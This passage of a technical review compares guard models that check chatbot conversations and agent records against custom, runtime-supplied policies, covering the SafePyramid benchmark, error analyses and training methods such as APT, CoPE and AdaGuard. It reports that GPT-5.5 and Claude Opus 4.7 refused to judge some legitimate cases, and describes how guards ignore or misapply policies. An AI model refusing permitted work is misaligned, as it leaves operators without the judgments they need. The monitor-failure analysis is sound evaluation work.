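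Public comparisons of guards rarely test custom policies. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, tested both gpt-oss-safeguard models but gave them the same broad safety policy for all three datasets. It lists the ability to follow a policy supplied at runtime as something future benchmarks should measure.

### How SafePyramid works

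SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne released in June 2026, directly tests how well guards apply rules given at inference. It has 1,000 user-chatbot conversations, averaging about 13 turns each, in ten domains such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, 3,000 in all. The guard has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

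| Level | What the policy contains | Rules per policy | Violated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Independent rules | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| L1 | The same rules, plus exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 | Rules with exceptions and conditions, in an invented framework | 33.0 | 6.8 |

In one of the privacy conversations, the founder of a startup wants to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. The chatbot helps, while repeatedly suggesting a lawyer. The policies for this conversation include all four types of rule in the benchmark:

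- **Decisive rules** are ones that the conversation clearly either satisfies or breaks. One forbids code for storing personal recordings unless the same reply recommends consulting a professional. The chatbot gave code and made the recommendation, so it complied.
- **Distractor rules** are on the topic but concern something that never happened. One forbids instructions for scraping voice recordings from public websites.
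- **Exception rules** waive another rule and put a different requirement in its place. The policy forbids database designs meant to get around consent checks, but an exception waives this ban if the user says a boss is demanding the design. The chatbot must then warn that the boss's claim to authority needs independent legal verification.
- **Conditional rules** make another rule stricter in certain circumstances. If the user pleads a tight deadline and asks for code, recommending a professional is no longer enough. The chatbot must also say that the code is for educational purposes and warn of legal penalties for deploying it without resolving consent.

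The chatbot gave no warning about penalties, so its reply, which complied at L0, is a violation at L1. Across the whole policy, three of the six L0 violations disappear at L1 and four new ones appear, all for the same conversation. This test uses policy counterfactuals of the kind that *SingGuard* used for training.

At L2, the same conversation falls under a fictional "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol". A dialogue enters "Contested Standing" when the user claims a legal exemption that the chatbot hasn't checked using a defined procedure. The chatbot must then withhold "Deployment-Ready Material", which includes code. A guard can't apply this rule without reading the definitions.

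### Results on whole policies

The table gives exact-match scores for models reading the whole policy at once. Zhang and colleagues tested the two gpt-oss-safeguard models and ten general models, four of which appear here.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
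| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best model because it has the highest average matching rate, which is more lenient than exact match alone. It averages the share of cases that pass at four levels of strictness, from exact match to one that allows misses and false additions of up to 30% of the number of violated rules. On exact match alone, Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead at L0 and L2.

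The guards' scores fell much further than the general models' between L0 and L1, possibly in part because the policies are longer. The conversations are the same at both levels, but the average input grows from 1,600 tokens to 2,800, so the added rules alone are about twice the maximum length that OpenAI recommends for a whole policy.

### What exact match hides

Exact match gets harder to achieve as a policy gets longer, even if a guard's accuracy on each rule stays the same. If a guard judges any single rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all K rules right with probability p^K. Its accuracy per rule is therefore the K-th root of its exact match. For GPT-5.5 at L0, where K is 16.1 and exact match is 0.540, this gives an accuracy per rule of 0.962.

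| Estimated accuracy per rule | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 94% | 87% | 83% |
| A guard that never flags anything | 66% | 78% | 79% |

The bottom row is the share of rules that the conversations don't violate.

On this estimate, GPT-5.5 was as accurate per rule at L1 as at L0. A model with its per-rule accuracy at L0 would judge all 28.7 rules of an average L1 policy correctly 33% of the time, and GPT-5.5 scored 35.3%. Most of its drop from 54.0% at L0 therefore comes from having more rules to judge. By the same reasoning, it should have scored 28% at L2, but it scored 12.9%, so the invented frameworks made individual rules harder for it to judge.

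The exceptions and conditions themselves seriously hurt gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's performance. If it had kept its L0 accuracy at L1, its exact match would have been about 18%, but it was 2.0%. At L2, its estimated accuracy was 83%, barely better than it would have scored by flagging nothing.

These figures are approximations, because errors aren't independent and policies vary in length. They can be roughly checked against the benchmark's rule disagreement rate, which divides a model's errors by the number of rules that either the model or the answer key lists as violated. Combined with the average number of violated rules, this rate puts GPT-5.5's accuracy per rule at about 96% at both L0 and L1, and between 91% and 94% at L2. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the ranges are 92% to 94% at L0, 76% to 89% at L1 and 57% to 86% at L2. The estimates in the table are at or slightly above the top of most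 of these ranges, so they may be slightly too high. At L1 and L2, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b may even have done worse than it would have by flagging nothing.

Exceptions and conditions probably caused GPT-5.5 some errors too. Many of the rules added at L1 have triggers that the conversation doesn't meet, and if those rules are easy to dismiss, they raise the average accuracy per rule. The disagreement rate, which excludes rules that the model correctly leaves unflagged, rose from 10.3% at L0 to 15.3% at L1.

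Exact match is also a poor measure of whether a guard would block the right conversations, since a typical SafePyramid conversation breaks five or six rules and finding any one of them is enough to block it. One of the more lenient scores allows one missed rule and one wrongly added rule when a conversation breaks five to nine rules. On that score, GPT-5.5 gets 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% at the three levels, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gets 72.0%, 16.5% and 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each model correctly decided whether to allow or block a conversation.

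### Typical mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also examined samples of GPT-5.5's errors. In 54% of the sampled errors on decisive rules, GPT-5.5 had matched words from the rule without checking what the chatbot had claimed. For example, one rule forbade suggesting that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing a lot of the text. The chatbot had said that some people might argue this but that most guidelines reject it, and GPT-5.5 flagged the reply anyway.

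Most of the sampled errors on distractor rules (58%) came from ignoring a qualifier. For example, GPT-5.5 flagged the advice to "delete it after the event, perhaps" under a rule that bans only exact deletion deadlines for biometric data. On exception rules, the most common mistake (43%) was to apply an exception whose conditions the conversation didn't meet.

The retail bank's guard could easily make the same mistakes. It might block a reply that says "some analysts recommend buying Acme, but I can't advise you", or treat a vague remark about risk as the disclosure that the licensed adviser's policy requires. An organisation that writes its own test cases should include near misses like these, because obvious violations alone won't reveal such mistakes.

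### Judging one rule at a time

The most effective remedy for the guards was to ask about one rule per call and combine the answers. The average matching rate of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, close to GPT-5.5's 54.2% on whole policies. The smaller guard rose from 22.5% to 44.5%, and GPT-5.5 only from 54.2% to 55.5%. The gains in exact match differ considerably by level:

| Exact match, whole policy → one rule at a time | L0 | L1 | L2 |
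|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% → 47.8% | 35.3% → 51.5% | 12.9% → 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% → 46.5% | 2.0% → 42.3% | 0.2% → 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% → 37.5% | 2.3% → 28.4% | 0.0% → 5.2% |

At L1, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b went from almost never finding the full set of violations to beating GPT-5.5's score on whole policies. By the same root calculation, its accuracy per rule rose from 87% to 97%. It could evidently apply most of the rules, but failed when it had to track nearly 30 of them and their connections at once.

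However, in the one-rule test, Zhang and colleagues also worked out in advance which exceptions and conditions applied to each rule, so the models did not have to. At L0, where rules have no such connections, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 8. Much of the 40-point gain at L1 may therefore come from organising the policy rather than from splitting it up. A company could organise its policy once, when writing it, and perhaps get part of the benefit without the extra calls, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

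The extra calls are a serious drawback, because an average L1 policy needs 29 calls instead of one, and each one must process the conversation again. A company could reserve this method for doubtful cases or a few important rules.

Three other policy-configurable guards could take only the one-rule test because they can't output a list of violated rules. Their average matching rates were 27.6% for FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, 6.5% for DynaGuard-8B (which was fine-tuned to check conversations against user-written rules) and 0.6% for ShieldLM-14B-Qwen. A guard that accepts a custom policy may therefore be very poor at applying it.

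### More reasoning and agent harnesses

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra effort made little difference at L0 but raised the matching rate by 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 points at L2. The general models' scores in the main results already include this benefit, because each model ran at its highest effort setting. An operator who chooses a low setting to save time is likely to get worse results on complicated policies.

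They also tried agent harnesses, programs that let a model work through a task in steps and check its intermediate results. On a subset of 900 cases, OpenAI's Codex raised GPT-5.4's average matching rate from 56.0% to 58.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Code raised it to 57.9%. Claude Code helped Claude Opus 4.7 more, raising its rate from 55.2% to 60.4%. Opus 4.7's exact match rose from 33.3% to 41.1% at L1, but only from 19.4% to 20.4% at L2. These harnesses were built for programming, and one designed for checking policies might do better.

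### The reliability of the answer key

Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations in SafePyramid, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level. For each policy, the three models that hadn't written it decided by majority vote which rules the chatbot had broken. Domain experts reviewed random samples and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time.

Even if only 2% of the labels in the answer key were wrong, and the errors were independent, a perfect guard's exact-match score would be only about 72% at L0, 56% at L1 and 51% at L2. Zhang and colleagues did not test trained human moderators, so nobody knows what the highest realistic score is.

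Some labels are debatable. In the voice-recording conversation, the founder mentions pressure from a boss, and the chatbot replies that such claims to authority need verification and recommends consulting a professional. The answer key still marks this reply as a violation of the exception, which requires a warning about independent *legal* verification before implementation. A human moderator might well accept the reply.

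Zhang and colleagues also left refusals out of the scores. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. In a live system, a refusal is a failure because it leaves the case unjudged. Counting refusals as errors would lower GPT-5.5's average exact match from 34.9% to about 32%.

The invented frameworks make L2 a good test of whether a model can learn new concepts from a prompt, but a poor guide to results on ordinary company policies. A bank's rules on investment advice, for example, use familiar terms and contain exceptions, so they are probably closer to L1. Real policies may also have fewer rules, or fewer that apply to any one conversation.

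### Do guards read the rules?

A guard can score well on a benchmark without using the policy if the violations sound bad enough. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple model that saw only which words appear in a case, and not the policy. Its AUC for separating violations from acceptable cases was above 0.90 on SafePyramid and 0.98 on DynaBench, an earlier benchmark of user-written rules. A high yes-or-no score on either benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a guard is following the policy. Exact match on SafePyramid is less exposed to this problem because a guard can't name the violated rules without reading them.

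Sadhu and colleagues then built a test in which a guard cannot work out the answer from the rule alone or the case alone. Each of its 200 items combines two rules with two cases, and each case breaks one rule and complies with the other. In an invented example, one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days and the other requires it to keep them for at least 90 days. One case describes records deleted after 30 days and the other describes records deleted after 400. A guard that guesses at random would get all four combinations of rule and case right on 6.25% of items.

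Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard got all four right on at most 0.5% of items, which was predictable because these fixed-taxonomy guards can't take the rule as input. But LPG-4B, which does receive the rule, got all four right on only 1.0%. In a related test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same behaviour, and LPG changed its verdict in 7.1% of cases. It still cited the position of the relevant rule correctly more than 90% of the time, so a correct citation doesn't show that the rule determined the verdict.

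A general model with 8 billion weights never got all four combinations right when it had to answer immediately, but it did so on 74.4% of items when it could reason in writing first. The 74.4% comes from a sample of only 40 items, with a margin of error from 59% to 85%. Sadhu and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before it answers and so may well avoid the failure they found in faster guards.

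*LPG* (2026), which introduced the LPG guard, reports a similar weakness in other guards. Its experiment deleted only the rule that a conversation broke, so the verdict should have changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% with reasoning switched on, while DynaGuard-8B did so only 36% of the time. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the rules were reordered, whereas Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. Before relying on an edited policy, an organisation can run the same check by deleting a rule and testing whether the guard now allows the cases that broke it.

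### Results since SafePyramid

Developers have released stronger models since June 2026, but no SafePyramid scores for them appear to have been published. The figures for general models are therefore probably lower than an organisation could achieve now.

The newest related results come from *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of 1,000 test cases, mostly records of what AI agents did, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. GPT-5.2 found the exact set of violated rules in 52.7% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 61.0%, and the paper's own guard, AdaGuard-8B, in 77.1%. Half of the cases contain no violation, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored so low because it flagged far too much. It caught 94% of violating cases, but more than half of the rules it named had not been violated.

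AdaGuard's lead comes partly from training on other cases from the same dataset. On DynaBench, which it had not trained on, GPT-5.2 led instead, with 82.9% to AdaGuard-8B's 70.7%.

AdaGuard's exact match did not fall on long policies. It was still 77.2% with 51 to 100 rules, which by the root calculation would mean more than 99% accuracy per rule. But the calculation fits this test badly, because a guard that correctly finds no violation in a case gets every rule right at once, regardless of how many there are. For the same reason, SafePyramid's steep drops may exaggerate the difficulty of long policies in a deployment where most messages break no rule.

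## Training experiments with guards taught to follow many policies

Some guards in those tests kept their verdict even after the rule behind it was removed from the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause this because it often doesn't require a guard to use the policy.

### Why a guard can ignore its policy

Suppose the retail bank trains a guard on 10,000 labelled replies and puts its policy at the top of every prompt. Because the policy never changes, it can't help the guard predict which replies the bank blocks. The guard could reach a perfect training score by learning from the labelled replies alone, without using the policy.

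Call the content X, the policy P and the correct label Y. Conditional mutual information measures how much the policy adds for a guard that already knows the content:

I(Y; P | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about the label in bits. The first term is the uncertainty that remains given the content alone, and the second is what remains given both the content and the policy. Their difference, I(Y; P | X), is the most that reading the policy can reduce the guard's average training error, when that error is measured in bits. If the policy is always the same, the two terms are equal and I(Y; P | X) = 0, so training doesn't reward the guard for reading the policy.

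Four training rows show how policy counterfactuals change this:

| Row | Reply to judge (X) | Policy in the prompt (P) | Label (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes, buy before Thursday," with the disclosure | Retail bank | Block |
| 2 | An explanation of what an earnings report is | Retail bank | Allow |
| 3 | "Yes, buy before Thursday," with the disclosure | Licensed adviser | Allow |
| 4 | An explanation of what an earnings report is | Licensed adviser | Allow |

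In rows 1 and 2, the reply alone determines the label, so H(Y | X) = 0 and the policy adds no information. Across all four rows, the recommendation is equally likely to have either label, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, while the explanation's label is certain. The average uncertainty is therefore H(Y | X) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits. Knowing the policy removes all of it, so I(Y; P | X) = 0.5 bits. A guard that ignores the policy can get at most three of the four rows right.

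Adding more policies doesn't help if each one comes with its own kind of content. If a developer merged a bank's data with a games company's data, the guard could infer from the content which policy applied. The training data has to include the same, or at least very similar, content under policies that classify it differently.

Even then, a guard can learn a shortcut. "Allow everything under the adviser's policy" fits rows 3 and 4, but it is wrong because the adviser's policy blocks recommendations that lack the disclosure. A guard probably needs to train on many policies with small differences between them before reading the policy becomes easier than memorising.

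The argument is about what training rewards. A guard may still apply written policies because it was built from a general model that could follow written instructions. But conventional fine-tuning can weaken that ability, as it did in the two models that almost stopped recognising financial categories.

### Editing the policy behind existing labels

Liu and colleagues designed Augmented Policy Training (APT) to prevent this without collecting new content. They start with the 24,096 Aegis prompts and their 12-category policy, and add one altered copy of each case. They make the copies in two ways:

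- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. An unsafe prompt always keeps at least one category that it violates, so the safe or unsafe label never changes, but the correct category number often does. After two deletions, for example, a question about injecting drugs moves from category 5 to category 3.
- Guideline editing takes a safe prompt and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change the policy so that the prompt violates it. One prompt asks whether obese people should pay higher insurance premiums. Claude adds a ban on advocating discriminatory pricing, and the label becomes unsafe. If no existing category can be adapted, Claude writes a new one, such as the ethical treatment of animals.

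Deletion accounts for 16,344 of the copies and editing for 7,752. Liu and colleagues tested the two separately by training Llama 3.2 1B on different versions of the data and giving it the unseen financial policy:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases only | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| With categories reordered | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
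| With guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

With editing alone, the guard caught every violation, but half of its flags were wrong. Editing only turns safe prompts into unsafe ones, so every altered policy in that run came with an unsafe label. The guard may have learned to treat an unfamiliar policy as a sign that the prompt is unsafe. Deletion breaks this pattern by adding 4,138 prompts that stay safe under an altered policy.

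Liu and colleagues left out edits that would permit unsafe prompts because an unsafe prompt may violate several categories, and a language model would have to exempt it from all of them without mistakes. APT therefore has no training cases in which a policy permits something that the standard policy forbids, which is the kind of case the licensed adviser would need.

The results depend heavily on the starting model:

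| Score on the financial policy | Untuned | Conventional fine-tuning | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, F1 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, category F1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, F1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B, category F1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

APT improved Llama a great deal. The 1B model slightly outperformed the untuned Llama 3.1 8B (0.81) and missed 45% of impartiality violations, compared with 92% after conventional fine-tuning. But it was still worse than Llama Guard 3 8B at naming the financial categories (0.39 against 0.53).

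Gemma was already good at the yes-or-no task, and APT only brought it back to about its untuned score. It improved on the policy it was trained on (from 0.82 to 0.87) and at naming financial categories. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful prompts whose policy mixes familiar and new categories, its recall fell from 74% untuned to 64% after conventional fine-tuning and 57% after APT. Fine-tuning a capable general model may therefore do little to improve an organisation's results on new policies.

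The financial scores may also be slightly too high. The models never trained on financial cases, but Liu and colleagues used 800 of them as validation data during development, which could have led them to choose settings that suited this policy. Two further tests did not have this problem. On the medical prompts, Llama's recall was 94% with conventional fine-tuning and 99% with APT. On the prompts based on regulations, it was 60% and 77%. Again, neither test can show whether APT also raised more false alarms.

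### Writing policies that contradict each other

Another approach is to write families of policies, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did in *CoPE* for a guard from the company Zentropi. They chose seven harm areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility. In each area they wrote a moderate policy and four variants, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also wrote three to five versions of each policy that differed only in a definition, for example by removing one protected group from a hate-speech policy. An area could have up to about 25 policies, all applied to the same posts.

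The training only works if the policies are clear. A model can do fairly well on "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. To find such ambiguities, Chakrabarti and colleagues used a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
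3. People review the posts whose labels differ and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity.
4. The cycle repeats until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

Elsewhere, Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement between human raters. That is a different test, because a tool may treat two wordings consistently even when two moderators disagree about both.

They then trained a single LoRA adapter on Gemma 2 9B for all the policies. The guard receives a policy and a post, and answers 0 or 1. The published results cover five of the seven areas:

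| F1 on held-out policies and posts | CoPE | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

Neither the test policies nor the test posts appeared in training, so CoPE can't have memorised the answers. But every test policy closely resembles policies in the training data, which cover the same harm area in the same format and may differ by a single protected group. The same tool also labelled the training and test data, so CoPE could have learned its labelling patterns, while GPT-4o could not. The results are good evidence that CoPE can handle an edit to a hate-speech policy, or a level of strictness between two it has seen, but weak evidence that it could apply a bank's policy on investment advice, which is outside the seven harm areas in its training data.

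The only outside test was Ethos, a public hate-speech benchmark. CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%, while two fixed-taxonomy guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, scored 83% and 82%. A guard can evidently do well on Ethos just by recognising hate speech, so it isn't a good test of whether a guard can read a policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also excluded rules that depend on an author's intentions, the truth of a claim or other information outside the post. CoPE's training therefore did not cover organisational facts, such as whether a client has signed an advisory agreement.

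### Covering many kinds of rule

DynaGuard's training data covers a much wider range of subjects. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and one that limits returns to orders from the last 60 days. They combined these rules into 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules but some with dozens, and had language models write a conversation for each policy.

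GPT-4o then judged each rule separately, because general models are more accurate that way. The guard has a harder task because it gets the whole policy at once and has to determine whether the conversation breaks any of the rules. People checked 743 of the labels and agreed with 92.6% of them.

The training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 cases, half from the DynaBench collection and half from general safety datasets. A third of the cases include written reasoning before the label. The second is reinforcement learning on 11,000 cases. The model writes several answers to each case, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

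Hoover and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to test what each dataset contributed. The DynaBench test set has 543 cases, and none of its rules appear in the training policies. WildGuard's test set covers general safety.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | DynaBench, F1 | WildGuard, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| General safety | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| DynaBench | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Half of each, same total | 66.7 | 77.2 |
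| Half of each, 80,000 supervised cases | 71.8 | 74.5 |

Training on DynaBench data raised the WildGuard score by 27 points, although the data contains no general safety policy, while training on general safety data raised the DynaBench score by only 7 points. Training on varied rules therefore transferred to an unfamiliar subject much better than training on a fixed set of harms. Some of the improvement may only reflect learning the task's format, since the 8B version of Qwen3 scored 60.7 on DynaBench without fine-tuning, far above the 4B version's 26.7.

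DynaGuard can also follow instructions unrelated to safety. In one experiment, Ministral 8B answered prompts that came with precise writing instructions, and DynaGuard checked the answers using those instructions as its policy. When it found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, whereas feedback from three other guards did not improve it.

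The main weakness of the data is that each conversation was written for its own policy, so its wording may reveal the label. This could explain why Sadhu and colleagues' word-only model did so well on DynaBench, and perhaps also why DynaGuard-8B did poorly on SafePyramid and in the rule-deletion test.

Feng and colleagues built a smaller dataset for AdaGuard, called AdaptiveSafety, with 10,939 training cases and three kinds of variation. Policy counterfactuals change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but keep the record of what the agent did. Behavioural counterfactuals change the record under the same policy, for example by having the agent refuse a request it previously carried out. Structural changes reorder or renumber the rules, or add relevant rules that the agent did not break, to teach the guard which changes should not affect its verdict.

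AdaGuard starts from Qwen3Guard, a fixed-taxonomy guard, and goes through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the list of violated rules that the guard gives. A perfect list earns 1 and an unusable answer earns −1. A list with missing or extra rules earns

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq

F_set is the F1 score of the guard's list of broken rules against the correct list, and F_seq is a similar score that also takes order into account. If an agent broke rules 2 and 5 and the guard lists only rule 2, both scores are 0.67 and the reward is 0.33. A yes-or-no reward would count this answer as fully correct, so finding the second violation would not increase the reward.

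### Swapping test sets

Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard and DynaGuard on both test sets. About half of the cases in each set are violations, so guessing would score roughly 50%.

| Accuracy | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
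| GPT-5.2, prompted | 76.1% | 83.1% |

At both model sizes that the two families share, AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the benchmark built with its own training data. At 4B, AdaGuard led by 22 points on AdaptiveSafety, and DynaGuard led by 2.4 points on DynaBench. Both scored well above chance on the other's benchmark, so each had learned something that generalised beyond its own training data.

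AdaGuard-0.6B scored 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety, well above GPT-5.2, but did no better than guessing on DynaBench. A buyer who saw only the AdaptiveSafety score would badly overestimate how well this guard could apply the buyer's own policy.

The two sets differ in format as well as policies. In AdaptiveSafety, 883 of the 1,000 cases are records of agents' actions, while DynaBench consists of conversations. DynaGuard may therefore have done poorly because of the unfamiliar format rather than the unfamiliar rules. Feng and colleagues caution that AdaGuard's DynaBench result does not establish that it can transfer to new policies without further training.

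### Testing on new websites

A stricter test keeps the data source the same but leaves one setting out of training. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* with PolicyGuard-4B, which checks whether a web-browsing agent has broken a policy. They collected 733 records of an agent working in WebArena, a collection of test websites. GPT-4o wrote candidate policies, and the researchers kept 2,195, including a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step.

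The PolicyGuardBench benchmark pairs the records with policies to make 59,997 cases. Each record appears about 80 times on average, under different policies and often with different labels, so the benchmark contains policy counterfactuals without anyone editing a rule. But some of the acceptable cases pair a record with a random policy, and a guard may be able to label these correctly just by recognising that the policy is about something else.

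PolicyGuard-4B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. On records outside its training data, it was 90.1% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the untuned model and 90.5% for the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. As a live check on an agent, it raised the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a policy from 10.2% to 16.3%. Most of its errors were missed violations, often of limits an agent exceeds gradually, such as a cap on total spending.

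Wen and colleagues tested how well the guard handled new domains by training it on four of the five websites and testing it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the familiar sites and 90.8% on the unseen ones, and was at least 90% on every unseen site.

A drop of 2.5 points is small, but the change was also small, because the same agent produced all the records using the same vocabulary of clicks, scrolls and form entries, and GPT-4o wrote the policies for every site. A company with its own software and compliance team would differ in all of these ways. The scores also depend on imperfect labels. The language model gpt-oss-120b assigned most of them, and people who relabelled 287 cases agreed with only 89.8% of the labels. A guard that scores above 90% may therefore have partly learned the labelling model's mistakes.

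### The same image under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether an image guard uses its policy. Its benchmark has 265 images, each shown under seven or eight combinations of policies on average. For example, a medical site might allow nudity that a family site blocks. The paper's Policy Shift Score takes pairs of cases with the same image and opposite labels, and counts a pair only if the guard gets both right. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same answer in both cases and scores zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing guard, had an average F1 of 59.2 but a shift score of 3.2.

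Song and colleagues' method of labelling images could also be useful to organisations. Three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or has a medical context, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A program then applies each policy to the facts. When a policy changes, the program can relabel every image without further annotation, as long as the recorded facts cover the new rule.

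They trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning with the order and numbering of the policies shuffled. The second used matched pairs, with the same image under one policy that blocks it and another that permits it, and added a term to the training error:

L_pair = max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

Here s⁺ is the guard's score for "block" under the policy that forbids the image, and s⁻ is its score under the policy that permits it. The error is zero only when s⁺ exceeds s⁻ by at least the margin m, so the guard has to score the same image differently when the policy changes.

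Training on the matched pairs helped only when it included this term. The 7B model's average F1 was 72.9 after the first stage, and training on the pairs lowered it to 59.2 without the term but raised it to 76.9 with it. A guard benefits from reading the policy when the data contains policy counterfactuals, but ordinary training may still not teach it to. APT and CoPE improved with ordinary training, however, so the extra term isn't always necessary.

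The benchmark also keeps 12 policies out of training:

| Model | Familiar policies, F1 | Held-out policies, F1 | Held-out policies, shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 29.0 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 67.0 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| Human reviewers | 89.1 | 91.1 | not reported |

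PolicyShiftGuard-7B was almost as good as people on familiar policies but fell by 20 points on held-out ones, and the 3B model fell by 38. People found the held-out policies no harder, so the drops probably come from the limits of the training. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not trained on the benchmark, had a higher F1 than PolicyShiftGuard-7B on held-out policies but was less reliable when the correct answer changed with the policy. Song and colleagues' headline F1 of 76.9 averages the familiar and held-out results, so it overstates how well the guard would do with an entirely new policy.

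### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Several of these guards were trained with reinforcement learning, which some researchers think preserves a model's ability to follow new policies better than supervised fine-tuning does. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* by training an image model under one policy at a time and testing it under five. The policies range from policy 1, which permits every test image, to policy 5, which forbids even images of kissing. The table shows accuracy for policy 1 and F1 for the others.

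| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Supervised, policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, policy 1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Supervised, policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Reinforcement, policy 4 | 43 | 19 | 39 | 75 | 74 |
| Supervised, policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement, policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

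Supervised fine-tuning on policy 1 is an extreme case of the information argument. Every training example had the same policy and the same label, so the model learned to call every image safe.

Reinforcement learning avoided this collapse, but mostly because it changed the model very little. No score moved more than about 5 points from the untuned model's. After training on policy 1, the model was still only 50% accurate on it, although "safe" was always the right answer. Policy 4 gives the best evidence for reinforcement learning, which matched supervised fine-tuning on that policy and beat it by 15 points on policy 5. The test had only 62 pairs of images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

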